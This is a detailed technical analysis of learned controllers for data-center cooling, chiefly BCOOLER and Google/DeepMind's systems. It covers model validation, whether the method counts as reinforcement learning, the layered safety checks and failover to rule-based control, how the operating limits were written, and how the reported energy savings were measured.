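The most serious failure came from the training data, which covered less than a year of operation under the rule-based controller. That controller's rules were fixed, so many of the settings never changed. A network could predict the plant's power well from the weather, the load and the other readings, so training did little to make it use the settings. When the team examined the early models, they found that the predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all.

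Ordinary accuracy tests could not reveal that a model ignores the settings. They compare predictions with what happened under the old rules, and such a model can still do well on them. But the controller has to predict what would happen under other settings. If all ten networks ignore the settings, every candidate gets the same predicted power and the same disagreement, so the software has no basis for choosing between them, and the filter either passes every candidate or rejects them all. Disagreement between the networks gives no warning, because they all have the same fault.

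Lazic and colleagues had avoided the problem on Google's air handlers by varying the settings at random, limiting the size of each change to protect the equipment (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). BCOOLER had to start from the plant's existing records.

### Testing whether the model responds

The team tested the predictions by changing one thing and working out what should happen. They first listed a few dozen relationships from experts' knowledge and the historical data. For example, running too many chillers at low load wastes power. To estimate how much, they compared the plant's power use with one and with two chillers running, using historical records with similar weather.

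They then turned each relationship into tests. Each test takes a real moment from the data, changes one setting while holding everything else fixed, and compares the predicted change with the expected one. One test starts with the chillers set to 42°F, moves this setpoint up or down by 0.5°F, and checks the predicted change in energy use. Another starts with two chillers running and switches one off. In the early models, the predictions did not change at all when the number of chillers changed.

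The tests soon became too numerous to read one by one, so the team combined them into a single score:

score = average over relationships of ( average over data points of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ norm )

The norm is a typical size for the change, so relationships in kilowatts and in degrees count about equally. For most relationships it is the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy, the team chose a constant by hand because most of the variation in energy use comes from the weather. If the expected change is 6 kW and the norm is 10 kW, a model that ignores the setting predicts no change and scores 0.6, while one that predicts 5 kW scores 0.1. This combined score, instead of ordinary prediction error, became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

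However, the score depends on what the engineers expected. If the plant behaved in a way they had not foreseen, a model that had learned the real behavior would score worse than one that had not. Some of the expected values come from the same records that had caused errors in the networks, although the team chose comparable conditions and checked the results against expert knowledge. Each test changes only one setting, but the controller can change all twelve at once, so a model could pass every test and still be wrong about how the settings act together.

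### The remedies

The team first cut the networks' inputs from the plant's 176 sensor readings to 50. For each prediction, they started with the settings that affect it directly, then added a handful of other important readings that they knew were not significant confounders.

A confounder here is something that changes together with a setting and also affects the result. Suppose the old rules always started a second chiller when the load was high. The records would show high power whenever two chillers were running, and a network could attribute all of it to the load or all of it to the second chiller. With fewer inputs, the network has fewer ways to predict power without using the settings.

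This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but the team accepted the larger error to get a model that responded correctly to the settings. More elaborate inputs, such as nonlinear combinations of readings, brought no major improvement.

The team also divided each network into sub-networks, each of which handles a group of predictions and receives only the inputs that group needs. Predicting water flow may need only the flow setting and a few readings near the pump, while predicting energy needs nearly every setting. In the team's tests, this version came much closer to the expected changes than a single network that shared all its inputs.

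The model still had not learned how the number of condenser-water pumps affects total power, though these pumps use a lot of it. The team then stopped training on the rule-based controller's records and used only data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though the old dataset was about ten times as large. Luo and colleagues suspect that settings in the old records moved together so closely that the networks could not separate the pumps' effect. BCOOLER's data covered a much wider range of settings, partly because of the exploration.

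Nobody measured how much each remedy contributed to the energy savings. The usual method is an ablation, which removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the rest performs. On a live plant, that would have meant running two versions side by side long enough to cover a full range of weather. The plants were also changing as the chillers fouled, the sensors drifted and the team improved the software that passed commands to the equipment. Luo and colleagues judged such comparisons infeasible during the experiments and reported none. Sub-networks did better than a single network on the team's own tests, but those tests measured agreement with what the engineers expected and did not directly measure energy use.

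The problem may have been milder at Google. Its operators had been entering the recommendation system's settings since 2016, so by the time direct control began, its records probably contained more varied settings than a fixed set of rules would have produced. Gamble and Gao don't say how they tested whether their networks had learned the effect of the settings.

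## Is this reinforcement learning?

Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER reinforcement learning, but Google's announcements never used that term for the systems in its own data centers. Evans and Gao wrote about machine learning and neural networks in 2016, and Gamble and Gao wrote about an "AI agent" in 2018. Others have since applied the term, and some cite the cooling work as a rare example of reinforcement learning in industry.

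### Where the label came from

In July 2016 Demis Hassabis said the system used a technique similar to the one in DeepMind's Atari-playing software, according to the Benton Foundation's summary of a Bloomberg story. Google's post did not discuss the control method, according to TWIML's *Google Uses Machine Learning to Cut Datacenter Power Usage*, so Hassabis's remark was the main evidence for calling the method reinforcement learning.

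The Atari program, known as a deep Q-network, uses temporal-difference learning, so its score for a move includes an estimate of the rewards that follow. Evans and Gao trained their networks on the average future PUE. In both cases a network scores the possible actions and the software picks the best one, but that may be the only similarity.

In an essay on the weaknesses of deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks), Irpan (2018) wrote that the best examples he could find in real products were two Google projects, one of them the data-center work. He guessed that Gao's 2014 network was used as a simulator in which a program could practice. No Google document describes such training, and the patent by Evans and colleagues describes a search over predicted outcomes. Irpan adds that Jack Clark of OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion, but Clark had also written the Bloomberg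 story that reported Hassabis's remark.

Trade publications were less cautious. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* described the 2018 controller as reinforcement learning that works by trial and error. Data Centre Magazine (2026) applied the label to the 2016 system.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds few adequately documented uses of reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. It counts BCOOLER but excludes Google's data centers "unless a public primary source establishes an RL controller rather than predictive control". Yet the same passage describes BCOOLER as building on "earlier reinforcement learning" for Google's data centers. The exclusion is therefore based on a lack of documentation, and it leaves open what kind of controller Google used.

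The closest substitute for the missing source is one sentence by Luo and colleagues, who write that their "core RL algorithm" is similar to the one that cools Google's data centers. This is a public, first-hand statement, but it came four years after the 2018 announcement and doesn't describe the earlier algorithm. Any attempt to classify Google's controller therefore has to start with BCOOLER, the algorithm that Luo and colleagues do describe.

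### What BCOOLER shares with reinforcement learning

BCOOLER fits the usual definition of reinforcement learning well. It acts on a plant, a meter measures the energy used, and the program changes its behavior in response. Irpan says reinforcement learning is easier when, among other conditions, the program can learn from the reward but cannot game it. Metered energy comes close to meeting that condition, but only because the temperature limits prevent the program from saving energy by letting the building get hot.

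BCOOLER also explored and, through daily retraining, learned from the results of its own actions, unlike a program that only forecasts energy use.

Rawat uses this loop to separate forecasting from sequential decision-making. If a program's actions don't affect the data it will see later, a forecast and a fixed rule are enough. Rawat also reports two checks from Horizon, Facebook's reinforcement-learning platform:

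- If nothing in the current state helps predict the next state, the problem has no sequence to learn.
- If no part of the state both responds to the action and helps predict the reward, the problem is a bandit, in which the program only needs to estimate the immediate return of each action.

A chiller plant passes both checks. For example, the chilled-water temperature responds to the chiller's setpoint and helps predict how much power the compressor will draw next.

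### What the short window leaves out

The case against calling BCOOLER reinforcement learning is that its training is ordinary regression. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a neural network to Monte Carlo targets amounts to regression. The software then searches for the action with the best predicted result, and energy used after the 15-minute window doesn't affect its choice.

If cooling the water further at dawn used an extra 30 kWh and saved 50 kWh in the afternoon, BCOOLER would not do it, because its window would include some or all of the extra 30 kWh but none of the saving. A program with a discount factor of 0.99 and five-minute steps would give half weight to energy used almost six hours later. It could learn to cool early if it had enough data to link the early cooling to the afternoon saving.

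Luo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning suits cooling partly because actions have long-term effects. But they either left the choices with the longest-lasting effects, such as how many chillers to run, to hand-written rules or excluded them from the project. The learned part mostly handled settings that act within minutes, which makes the task close to a bandit problem.

A controller with a short window can still count as reinforcement learning, because researchers often treat bandits as a simple case of it. Rawat's survey includes InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human ratings, and describes the reinforcement-learning stage of its training as a single-step bandit. The survey also counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning, despite its short window.

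### Model-predictive control

Engineers have another name for a controller that predicts and then searches. In model-predictive control, or MPC, a controller repeatedly solves a planning problem over a limited period, using an explicit model of the plant. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The controller reads the sensors.
2. Its model predicts how the plant would respond to a planned series of settings.
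3. An optimizer adjusts the whole series to find the lowest predicted cost within the limits.
4. The controller carries out only the first settings in the series, then starts again with new readings.

Suppose the controller plans to run a fan at 55%, then 60%, then 57%. It sets the fan to 55%, then makes a new plan at the next reading. If the servers have become less busy by then, the new plan might start at 52% instead of 60%. Planning again at every step limits the damage from errors in the model.

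BCOOLER also makes a new decision at every step, but it scores one set of settings at a time instead of planning a series of decisions. Each score reflects whatever the controller in the training data did next.

Luo and colleagues also distinguish their method from MPC by saying that MPC needs a detailed physics-based model, which engineers must build, validate and maintain for each building. But Google researchers had already run an MPC system without such a model.

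### The server-floor experiment

Lazic and colleagues worked on cooling one server floor of a Google data center, not on the chiller plant. Their controller set the fan speed and water valve of several dozen air handlers to keep the cold aisles at a target temperature and to hold a small pressure difference between the hot and cold aisles, so that cool air flowed across the servers.

The model was linear, which means that it predicted each reading as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

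x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1]

In this model, x contains the temperatures and pressures, u the fan and valve settings, and d the conditions the controller can't change, such as server load and the temperature of the incoming water. The matrices A, B and C contain the weights to learn. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses two and a half minutes of history. The researchers assumed that each reading depends only on nearby air handlers, and they reused the same weights along the regular rows of servers. Both choices reduced the data they needed.

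The model initially predicted that nothing would change. For the next three hours, the software changed every fan and valve setting by a random amount at each step, up to a fixed maximum, and kept each setting within a range that past operation had shown to be safe.

After that the controller planned ahead with the model, minimizing a score of this form over all steps and air handlers:

score = q × (reading − target)² + r × (setting − minimum setting)²

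The weights q and r set the trade-off between keeping temperatures and pressures accurate and limiting fan and water use. Each plan had about 1,200 variables, two for each air handler at each step. With 50 air handlers, for example, that would be 12 steps, or six minutes. With more than 20, the plan would be shorter than BCOOLER's 15 minutes. So how far ahead it plans does not distinguish this MPC system from BCOOLER.

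The researchers compared three versions of the model, each of which controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. They trained the first on the three hours of random variation, the second on a week of records from the existing controllers, and the third on three hours of data from a controller that always chose the settings it currently rated best, without exploring.

The model trained on random variation had the best (lowest) average score for fan power and water use, at 110.2. The model trained on the week of records scored 117.9, and the one trained on data without exploration scored 140.4. These averages cover only the moments when temperature and pressure were close to target. Over all moments, the first two models scored nearly the same, at 115.9 and 116.6. Lazic and colleagues consider the restricted comparison fairer because the controller trained on the week of records missed its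 targets more often. The advantage of exploration is therefore plausible, but it depends on restricting the comparison this way.

The existing controllers are also the reason the model learned so little from a week of records. They held the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water, so a model could learn that offset without learning what the fans and valves do. BCOOLER's early networks similarly made predictions without using the settings.

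### Where the 17.9 percent comes from

Lazic and colleagues next compared one day of MPC, using the same kind of temperature target as the existing controllers, with a week of those controllers. Their scores, again for moments close to target, were as follows:

| Incoming water | Server load | Existing controllers | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5°C or below | 70% of maximum or less | 95.3 | 106.4 |
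| Above 20.5°C | 70% of maximum or less | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| 20.5°C or below | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | All conditions | 142.2 | 116.7 |

MPC did 12% worse than the existing controllers with cool water and a light load, but 31% better with warm water and a heavy load. Over all conditions, its score was 17.9% lower.

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, call this a "rigorously documented" cost reduction of 17.9%. But the score contains squared terms, so it isn't a sum of money. If a valve with a minimum opening of 30% goes from 80% open to 75%, its term in the score falls by 19%, while water use falls by only about 6% if flow is roughly proportional to the opening.

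Cooling with the MPC system in this test cost 6% less than with the existing controllers. A version that controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly, and could therefore let it run slightly higher, cost 9.3% less. Lazic and colleagues put the potential saving at about 9% of server-floor cooling costs, but say a precise figure would require longer experiments. Their figures don't cover the chillers or the cooling towers.

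Jadhav and Liu also cite Lazic and colleagues as criticizing the 2016 claim of a 40% saving for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Lazic and colleagues made no such criticism. They wrote that DeepMind had shown that machine learning could improve PUE, and presented their own work as complementary.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Lazic and colleagues' paper, liked the field test but found little new in the method. One thought it obvious that a model would learn little from steady controllers' records. Another asked for a comparison with DeepMind's system, which would have been hard because the two systems control different equipment. A reviewer also objected that the incoming water temperature was different during the test without exploration. The researchers had sorted their results by water temperature, but only into two bands.

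The reviewers did not agree on a name either. Two called the work reinforcement learning, and the third called it MPC throughout. The abstract by Lazic and colleagues on Google's research site describes it as reinforcement learning "in the wild". So in 2018 researchers at Google used the term for a linear model and a plan a few minutes long. By that standard, a system can be both a reinforcement-learning controller and a predictive controller, so Rawat's choice between the two is a false one.

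### The 2016 and 2018 systems

The evidence differs for Google's two chiller-plant systems:

| | Recommendation system, 2016 | Direct controller, 2018 | BCOOLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity to reduce | Average future PUE | Future energy use | Plant energy use |
| How far ahead | An hour for temperature and pressure; not stated for PUE | Not stated | 15 minutes |
| Learns from its own actions | Not stated | Probably | Yes, daily |
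| Explores | Only in the patent | Not stated | 5% of cycles |
| Counts effects beyond the window | No evidence | No evidence | No |

The case for calling the 2016 system reinforcement learning is weak. Evans and Gao's post describes networks trained on historical records, but it doesn't say that Google retrained them on the new records produced when operators used the recommended settings. The patent includes an exploration mode, which Google may not have used. On this evidence, the system was a predictive model with a search over settings. Lazic and colleagues list Gao's 2014 white paper among earlier uses of MPC in building cooling, although that work was only used to advise engineers.

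The case is stronger for the direct controller. Gamble and Gao say that such systems improve with more data, and the number of training examples they report grew during months of automatic control, so some of the later examples probably recorded the results of the controller's own choices. Luo and colleagues don't list exploration or daily retraining among the differences between the direct controller and BCOOLER. The direct controller therefore probably used reinforcement learning in the same sense as BCOOLER, although no public document shows its training procedure.

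### What depends on the answer

Controllers described as reinforcement learning can plan over different lengths of time, which affects what they can do. A controller with a 15-minute window cannot choose to use more energy now for a benefit in the afternoon, or learn a strategy, useful or harmful, that works only over several hours. Peter Pellerzi described Google's system preparing for the weather two hours ahead, which would require a much longer window than BCOOLER's. He may have been right about Google's plants, or the controller may have had a more immediate reason to turn the chiller down.

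Whether the controller counts as reinforcement learning also affects what its cooling record is evidence for. Irpan's essay describes deep reinforcement learning as unstable. On a simple task of balancing a pendulum, three of his ten runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. He writes that supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, fails this way far less often.

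BCOOLER avoided much of this difficulty by turning the learning problem into supervised prediction. Irpan calls such simplification common among the successes. It also let BCOOLER work with about 300 samples a day, whereas most of Irpan's examples depended on almost unlimited practice. BCOOLER's results support using learned predictions and a filtered search on a plant whose settings take effect quickly, but they provide little evidence about programs that learn long strategies by trial and error. If Google's first cooling system was only a predictor with a search, one of the two production uses that Irpan found in 2018 was not deep reinforcement learning.

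## What stands between the learned controller and the machinery?

Google's direct controller outputs a list of numbers, such as a temperature for the cooling towers and a speed for a pump. Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that determine whether those numbers reach the machines and how long they stay in force: uncertainty estimation, two-layer verification, constant communication, continuous monitoring, automatic failover, smooth transfer, rules as a backup, and human override. They describe communication, monitoring, failover and smooth transfer only in a diagram, with one line for each.

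The patent application by Gao and colleagues gives much more detail about the on-site half of the system. It describes ways the system could work, so it doesn't prove what Google installed. But the application and the announcement come from some of the same people. Google's own copy of the announcement, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), credits a third author, Amanda Gasparik of Google, and all three are inventors on the application.

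### Checks in the cloud

Suppose a condenser-water pump is running at 500 rpm and the cloud software is evaluating a combination of settings that would raise the speed to 560 rpm.

The software estimates its confidence that the combination is a good one, and drops the combination if that confidence is low. This filters out settings that the plant has rarely used. If every record of the pump at 560 rpm comes from dry weather, for example, a prediction for a humid night is little better than a guess.

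Gamble and Gao don't explain how the software measures its confidence. BCOOLER used the disagreement between its networks, but they can all make the same mistake without disagreeing, and its early networks did. A monotonicity check can catch some of these errors by testing whether a prediction moves in the direction that physics requires, for example whether the predicted pump power rises when the pump speeds up. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) lists "monotonicity checks" among the safety methods in recent research on plant control. Google's eight mechanisms don't include one, although BCOOLER's team tested its networks in a similar way before deploying them.

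Two-layer verification also begins in the cloud, where the software compares its chosen settings with a list of safety constraints that the data center's operators defined. If 560 rpm is above the operators' maximum for that pump, the software can't send it, however much power it would save. This check depends on the operators having thought of the right limits.

### The narrowed operating range

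Google kept the controller within a narrow operating range for safety, and Gamble and Gao don't say how much more energy it could have saved with a wider one.

The more often the best setting lies outside the permitted range, the more energy the restriction wastes. Suppose the towers could safely return water at anything from 60°F to 85°F, and Google let the controller choose between 65°F and 80°F. The restriction makes no difference on a day when 72°F is best, but on a cold day when 61°F would use the least power, the controller can go no lower than 65°F. The smaller range probably also made the predictions more reliable, because the same amount of data covered fewer possible settings.

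The range still included settings that the staff did not normally use. Dan Fuenffinger, the operator Gamble and Gao quote, said the controller had learned to take advantage of winter weather and make colder water than usual. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Months of safe operation inside a narrow range are weak evidence that the settings added by a wider one would be safe.

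### Checks at the data center

If the combination passes verification in the cloud, the software sends it to the site. In the patent application, the message can go through a proxy that translates it into a common industrial protocol such as Modbus. The local control system then verifies the combination a second time, against its own constraints.

Gao and colleagues describe six conditions that would make the local control system stop using the cloud's settings:

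| What the local control system finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| An operator or the cloud software has turned off machine-learning mode | Uses the rule-based controller |
| Equipment has failed, or contact with other controllers or equipment is lost | Uses the rule-based controller |
| The cloud software has been silent for longer than a set time | Uses the rule-based controller and may turn off machine-learning mode |
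| A setting is outside its permitted range | Holds the last good settings, then uses the rule-based controller |
| Recent settings change too fast or vary too much | Holds the last good settings, then uses the rule-based controller |
| A sensor reading is outside its permitted range | Holds the last good settings, then uses the rule-based controller |

In the application's example of the range check, a site may run at most ten cooling towers and ten are already running. When the cloud software requests an eleventh, the local control system rejects the request.

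The check on recent settings catches erratic changes that a range check would miss. Suppose the cloud software sets a chiller to 44°F, then 50°F, 43°F and 51°F in four successive cycles. A range check would accept every value, because BCOOLER's chillers allowed 40–52°F. But the setting moves by 6°F to 8°F every five minutes, which suggests that the predictions have become unstable. A limit of 3°F per cycle would reject the second value. A setting that drifted in the wrong direction by half a degree per cycle would pass this check, and the range check would stop it only at the edge of the range. BCOOLER's software applied a similar limit earlier in the process by never proposing a change larger than a fixed step.

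The local control system seems to reject the whole set of settings if even one value is bad. The patent claims in a later version of Gao and colleagues' application describe a control system that adopts one set of settings, then rejects another that would cause unstable conditions and uses the default controller's settings instead. Rejecting the whole set makes sense because the cloud software chose the settings to work together. If the local control system accepted the new pump speed but not the new tower temperature, the plant would run on a combination that no network had evaluated.

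The second layer repeats some of the work of the first, but it runs on a different computer with a different list of limits, so it can catch a bug in the cloud software, a corrupted message or an outdated copy of the limits. It offers less protection against a limit missing from both lists, which is likely if the same operators wrote both from the same knowledge of the plant.

If 560 rpm passes, the local control system sends it to the pump as a new setpoint, and the pump's own controller brings the motor up to that speed. New sensor readings go back to the cloud for the next cycle.

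### Staying in contact

The software that chooses the settings runs in the cloud, so a broken network connection could leave the plant with settings that are no longer being updated. The cloud and the site therefore communicate constantly, and Gao and colleagues describe a "heartbeat" signal that shows the connection is working. If the local control system receives no heartbeat for longer than a set time, it goes back to the rules, which run on site without the connection.

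A short time limit would make the plant change controllers at every brief network fault, while a long one would keep it running on old settings as the load and the weather changed. The heartbeat also can't show whether the cloud software is choosing well, since a faulty model can still send signals on time.

### Returning to the rules

The checks so far examine settings before the plant uses them. A setting can pass all of them and still lead to water that is too warm, because the software can only predict later temperatures. The system therefore also monitors the results continuously. If this monitoring finds that the controller has broken a safety constraint, automatic failover takes control of the plant away from it.

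Monitoring depends on accurate sensors. BCOOLER's correction for the miscalibrated sensors inside the chillers was harmless because the limit used a different sensor, in the shared pipe, that was apparently accurate. If that sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the water would have been 2°F warmer than the limit allowed, and neither BCOOLER nor any monitor relying on the sensor would have detected the error. A range check catches a reading of 300°F, but not a plausible wrong one.

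ASHRAE's *data center controls reliability*, an article from the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, recommends planning for faults like this. It lists sensors, controllers and communication paths among the parts whose failure a control system's design must allow for, and it treats redundant sensors as one of five key areas of design. Redundant sensors would let the software compare two readings of the same temperature. Google's eight mechanisms cover a failed controller and a failed connection, but none deals specifically with a bad sensor.

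Gamble and Gao write that failover takes the plant to a "neutral state", which they don't define. The closest description is in the patent application, where the local control system holds the last known good settings and then switches to the rules. Holding the settings avoids an abrupt reaction to a fault, but the software chose them for the load and weather at the time, so they become less suitable the longer the plant holds them.

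Smooth transfer is meant to prevent sudden changes during a failover. For example, the learned controller might be running three towers at half speed when the rules would run two at full speed. If the plant switched at once, one tower would stop while the fans on the other two sped up, and the water temperature could swing before the machines' own control loops caught up. Gamble and Gao don't describe how the transfer works. The tests at the two Trane sites give some idea of how long the effects of a switch might last, because Luo and colleagues left the two hours after each switch out of their energy analysis to avoid counting one controller's effects toward the other.

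After a failover, the plant depends on its rule-based controller. Similar rules ran cooling plants for years before anyone used a neural network, but they can still be wrong. The ASHRAE article reports that, in its engineers' experience, poorly designed controls cause more major cooling failures in data centers than broken machinery does. The rules also have to match the current plant. If a site adds a chiller and updates only the learned controller, the backup will still follow rules written for the old plant.

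The last mechanism is human override. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take priority over the software's. They can therefore handle situations that no rule anticipated, such as a contractor working on a tower that the software lists as available. But an operator has to notice the problem in time and judge it correctly, and Google's operators had already doubted settings that turned out to save energy. None of the eight mechanisms protects the plant from a mistaken override, and human errors shut down the Aurora data center.

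### What Google has not published

Gamble and Gao say the direct controller operates "safely and dependably", but give no figures for its safety. Google has not published the confidence level below which the software drops a setting, how wide the permitted ranges are, or how long a silence counts as a lost connection. The patent application calls its thresholds "predefined" without giving values.

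Google has also not published how often the plants failed over or how often operators took control. A plant that makes one decision every five minutes makes about 79,000 in nine months, the period Gamble and Gao's performance figures cover. If the checks had rejected one decision in a thousand, the plant would have gone back to its rules about 79 times. If they had rejected none, the controller might have been very reliable, or the limits might have been too loose to catch anything. An outsider would need both the counts and the thresholds to tell which was true.

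### The switch at the Trane sites

Luo and colleagues report that the usual rules ran each plant by default at BCOOLER's two sites. BCOOLER sent its recommendations to the building's control software, which applied them only after an operator turned on a switch.

BCOOLER could lose control in several ways:

- It broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, and the plant automatically went back to the rules.
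- It produced no settings, because of a bug or because its limits contradicted one another, and the plant again went back automatically.
- The DeepMind and Google team, or Trane, became uncomfortable with its recommendations and turned it off.

An engineer could switch BCOOLER off at once, but it could not resume control until Trane, the company responsible for the building's controls, turned the switch back on.

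The local control system could also alter a command before passing it to the equipment. Gao and colleagues describe a simpler choice, in which it either uses the cloud's settings unchanged or switches to its own settings. Altering a command keeps the learned controller running, but the training data must then contain the altered value. If BCOOLER commands 3,000 gallons per minute and the local software reduces this to 2,600, recording 3,000 would teach the networks that this flow uses less power than it really does.

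### Turning experience into limits

All these safeguards need someone to write down what the plant must not do. Luo and colleagues, Trane and the facility managers wrote BCOOLER's 59 limits on the settings, which had to hold at all times, and its 24 limits on sensor readings, which nobody could guarantee would be met.

Each sensor limit applied to one sensor that the controller could influence, but the limit itself could move with other readings. One of them had this form:

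t₁ ≤ min( h₃, 3 + max( h₁, min( l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁) ÷ (h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂) ) ) )

Luo and colleagues explain that t₁ is a temperature and that the other symbols are a mixture of sensor readings and values chosen by the facility manager, which may change over time. They don't say what each one means. Suppose that t₁ is the temperature of the chilled water and o₁ is the temperature outdoors. Let l₂ be 60°F, h₂ 80°F, l₁ 50°F, h₁ 42°F and h₃ 52°F. The innermost part is then a straight line that falls from 50°F to 42°F as the outdoor temperature rises from 60°F to 80°F:

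- At 60°F outdoors, the line gives 50°F. Adding 3 makes 53°F, which is above the cap of 52°F, so the limit is 52°F.
- At 70°F outdoors, the line gives 46°F and the limit is 49°F.
- At 80°F or more outdoors, the line gives 42°F and the limit is 45°F.

On these assumptions, the formula requires colder water on hotter days. An experienced manager could apply that rule without writing it down. Luo and colleagues found that managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit but had great difficulty listing every limit beforehand. The managers had never needed to state them so precisely.

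### Limits that were wrong

The first list did not work well because limits that made sense separately could conflict. Suppose each chiller needs at least 1,500 gallons of condenser water per minute, one pump can deliver at most 1,800, and the manager wants only one pump running when the load is below 300 tons. If two chillers are running at a load of 280 tons, they need 3,000 gallons per minute, which the one permitted pump can't supply, so no combination of settings satisfies all three rules.

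Contradictions of this kind occurred at the real plants. In some cycles, the software filtered out every candidate, so the controller had nothing to send. This made the conflicting limits relatively easy to find, and the team corrected them with Trane.

A limit that was too strict caused no such failure, but it made BCOOLER save less energy than it could have. The team found these limits by regularly comparing BCOOLER's choices with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had chosen settings that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its limits had allowed them. Trane and the team then relaxed the limits. They had some grounds for this, since the plant had already run at those settings under the rule-based controller.

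A missing limit would have been the hardest error to find, because it would neither have left the software without candidates nor made BCOOLER more cautious than the rules. Someone would have had to see the plant in a bad state and recognize it, which the managers were good at. The option to turn BCOOLER off by hand therefore helped protect against problems that the 83 written limits did not cover.

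Some limits could also fail because of bad data. Luo and colleagues found sensors with missing, impossible or frozen readings, and some that used different units from the limits. Suppose a limit is 45°F and the sensor reports in Celsius. The limit would then never stop anything. Water at 10°C, for example, is 5°F too warm (50°F), but the software would compare 10 with 45 and accept it.

Luo and colleagues found many of these problems when they examined the plant's records, and they made a checklist that sped up the work at the second site. Others appeared during live operation. The software detected many of them automatically and could fill a short gap in a sensor's readings with a recent value. But the team discovered some only by watching BCOOLER closely or noticing that the plant had stopped accepting its settings.

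### The rule for the number of chillers

Hand-written rules set the number of chillers, based on engineers' knowledge of what was safe and an analysis of the plant's history. BCOOLER's model chose the other settings with that number fixed.

The two-hour limit on switching chillers meant that stopping one had consequences well beyond the 15 minutes the model could predict. Suppose two 500-ton chillers are running at 10:00 a.m. and the load is 450 tons. One chiller is enough, and stopping the other saves power for the next 15 minutes. But the load may reach 600 tons by 11:30. The plant would then be 100 tons short, leaving about 350 kW of heat in the building, and it might not be able to restart the second chiller until noon.

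Most of the model's other mistakes were easier to correct. If a pump ran too slowly, the controller could speed it up five minutes later.

A longer prediction window might have let the model make this decision, but the model would have had little data to learn from. A plant that can switch a chiller only once every two hours makes at most 12 such changes a day, compared with about 300 samples a day for the other settings. The model would also have had to predict the load two hours ahead, in buildings where the load depended on how many people were inside.

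Using a rule gave up some possible savings, because a rule can only approximate the best number. Wong and colleagues later proposed a hierarchical form of reinforcement learning, in which learned policies work on different time scales, so that software could learn slow decisions as well as fast ones. They tested it in simulation, where wrongly stopping a chiller does no harm.

Google's own controller did not choose the number of chillers, so the rules on site presumably did.

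### How often the controllers broke the limits

Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER kept its sensor readings within the limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to the rule-based controller's. They show this for one of the two sites, in a chart of each limit, and give no overall rate for either controller. They are less careful in the introduction, where they write that BCOOLER saved energy "while satisfying system constraints".

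The comparison suggests only that BCOOLER did not break the limits much more often than the system it replaced. But the team had written the list of limits for BCOOLER, and nobody had designed the rule-based controller to follow it. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them until the team and Trane corrected them. A count of violations also doesn't show how serious they were, because water that is 0.2°F too warm for five minutes breaks the limit, and so does water that is 5°F too warm for an hour.

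The automatic return to the rule-based controller makes the comparison even harder. When BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerable amount, it lost control of the plant. The rule-based controller may then have been in charge while the temperature recovered, so some of the violation could have been counted against it instead of BCOOLER. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each change of controller from their energy analysis, but they don't say whether they did the same when they counted violations, or how many times BCOOLER lost control this way.

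## How much energy did it save?

Google said in 2016 that its recommendation system cut cooling energy by up to 40%, and in 2018 that its direct controller was saving about 30%. At the two Trane sites, BCOOLER saved 9% and 13%. These percentages are hard to compare because each has its own measure, baseline and test:

| | Recommendation system, 2016 | Direct controller, 2018 | BCOOLER |
|---|---|---|---|
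| Reported saving | Up to 40% | 12% at launch, about 30% nine months later | 9% and 13% |
| Measure | Energy used for cooling | kW/ton | Energy used by the chiller plant |
| Baseline | The same site with the recommendations off | Past performance, before AI control | Tuned rules, on alternate days |
| Sites | One, unnamed | "Multiple", number not stated | Two |

### The 2016 test

Evans and Gao tested the recommendation system at a working data center and published a graph of one typical day. PUE dropped sharply when the team turned the recommendations on, stayed low, and jumped when the team turned them off.

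The jump back is good evidence that the system had an effect. Weather and server load mostly change gradually, so they are unlikely to explain a fall when the system was turned on and a rise when it was turned off.

The graph is weaker evidence of the size of the effect. If the recommendations were on during a cool night and off on a warm afternoon, part of the difference would come from the weather. The water in the plant also stores cold, so just after it was switched on, the software could save power by letting the water warm up a little, leaving heat to remove later. Evans and Gao don't say whether they allowed for the weather or the stored cold.

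The post also describes the saving in two ways. It is first given as "up to" 40%, which makes 40% the best case, but later the system could "consistently" achieve 40%, which makes it the usual case. The post doesn't give the number of days the tests lasted or the time of year.

### From cooling energy to the whole building

Evans and Gao say that the 40% cut in cooling energy equals a 15% cut in PUE overhead, once electrical losses and other non-cooling inefficiencies are counted. The two figures together give the share of the overhead that went to cooling:

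cooling share = 15% ÷ 40% = 37.5%

The post doesn't give the site's PUE, so the saving for the whole building depends on an assumption. At 1.12, the average for Google's fleet at the time, a hall whose servers draw 10,000 kW has an overhead of 1,200 kW, of which 450 kW is for cooling. A 40% cut saves 180 kW. The overhead falls to 1,020 kW and the PUE to about 1.10. The building had been drawing 11,200 kW in total, so it now uses 1.6% less energy. For any other PUE, the formula is:

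share of the building's energy saved = 15% × (PUE − 1) ÷ PUE

This gives 1.1% at a PUE of 1.08 and 2.5% at a PUE of 1.20.

Some news reports mistook the cut in overhead for a cut in the total. eWeek's *Google Taps AI to Cut Energy Used to Cool Its Data Centers* (2016) said that the tests had reduced "overall energy usage by 15 percent". That is impossible at a PUE of 1.12, because cooling, lighting and all other overhead make up only 10.7% of the building's energy.

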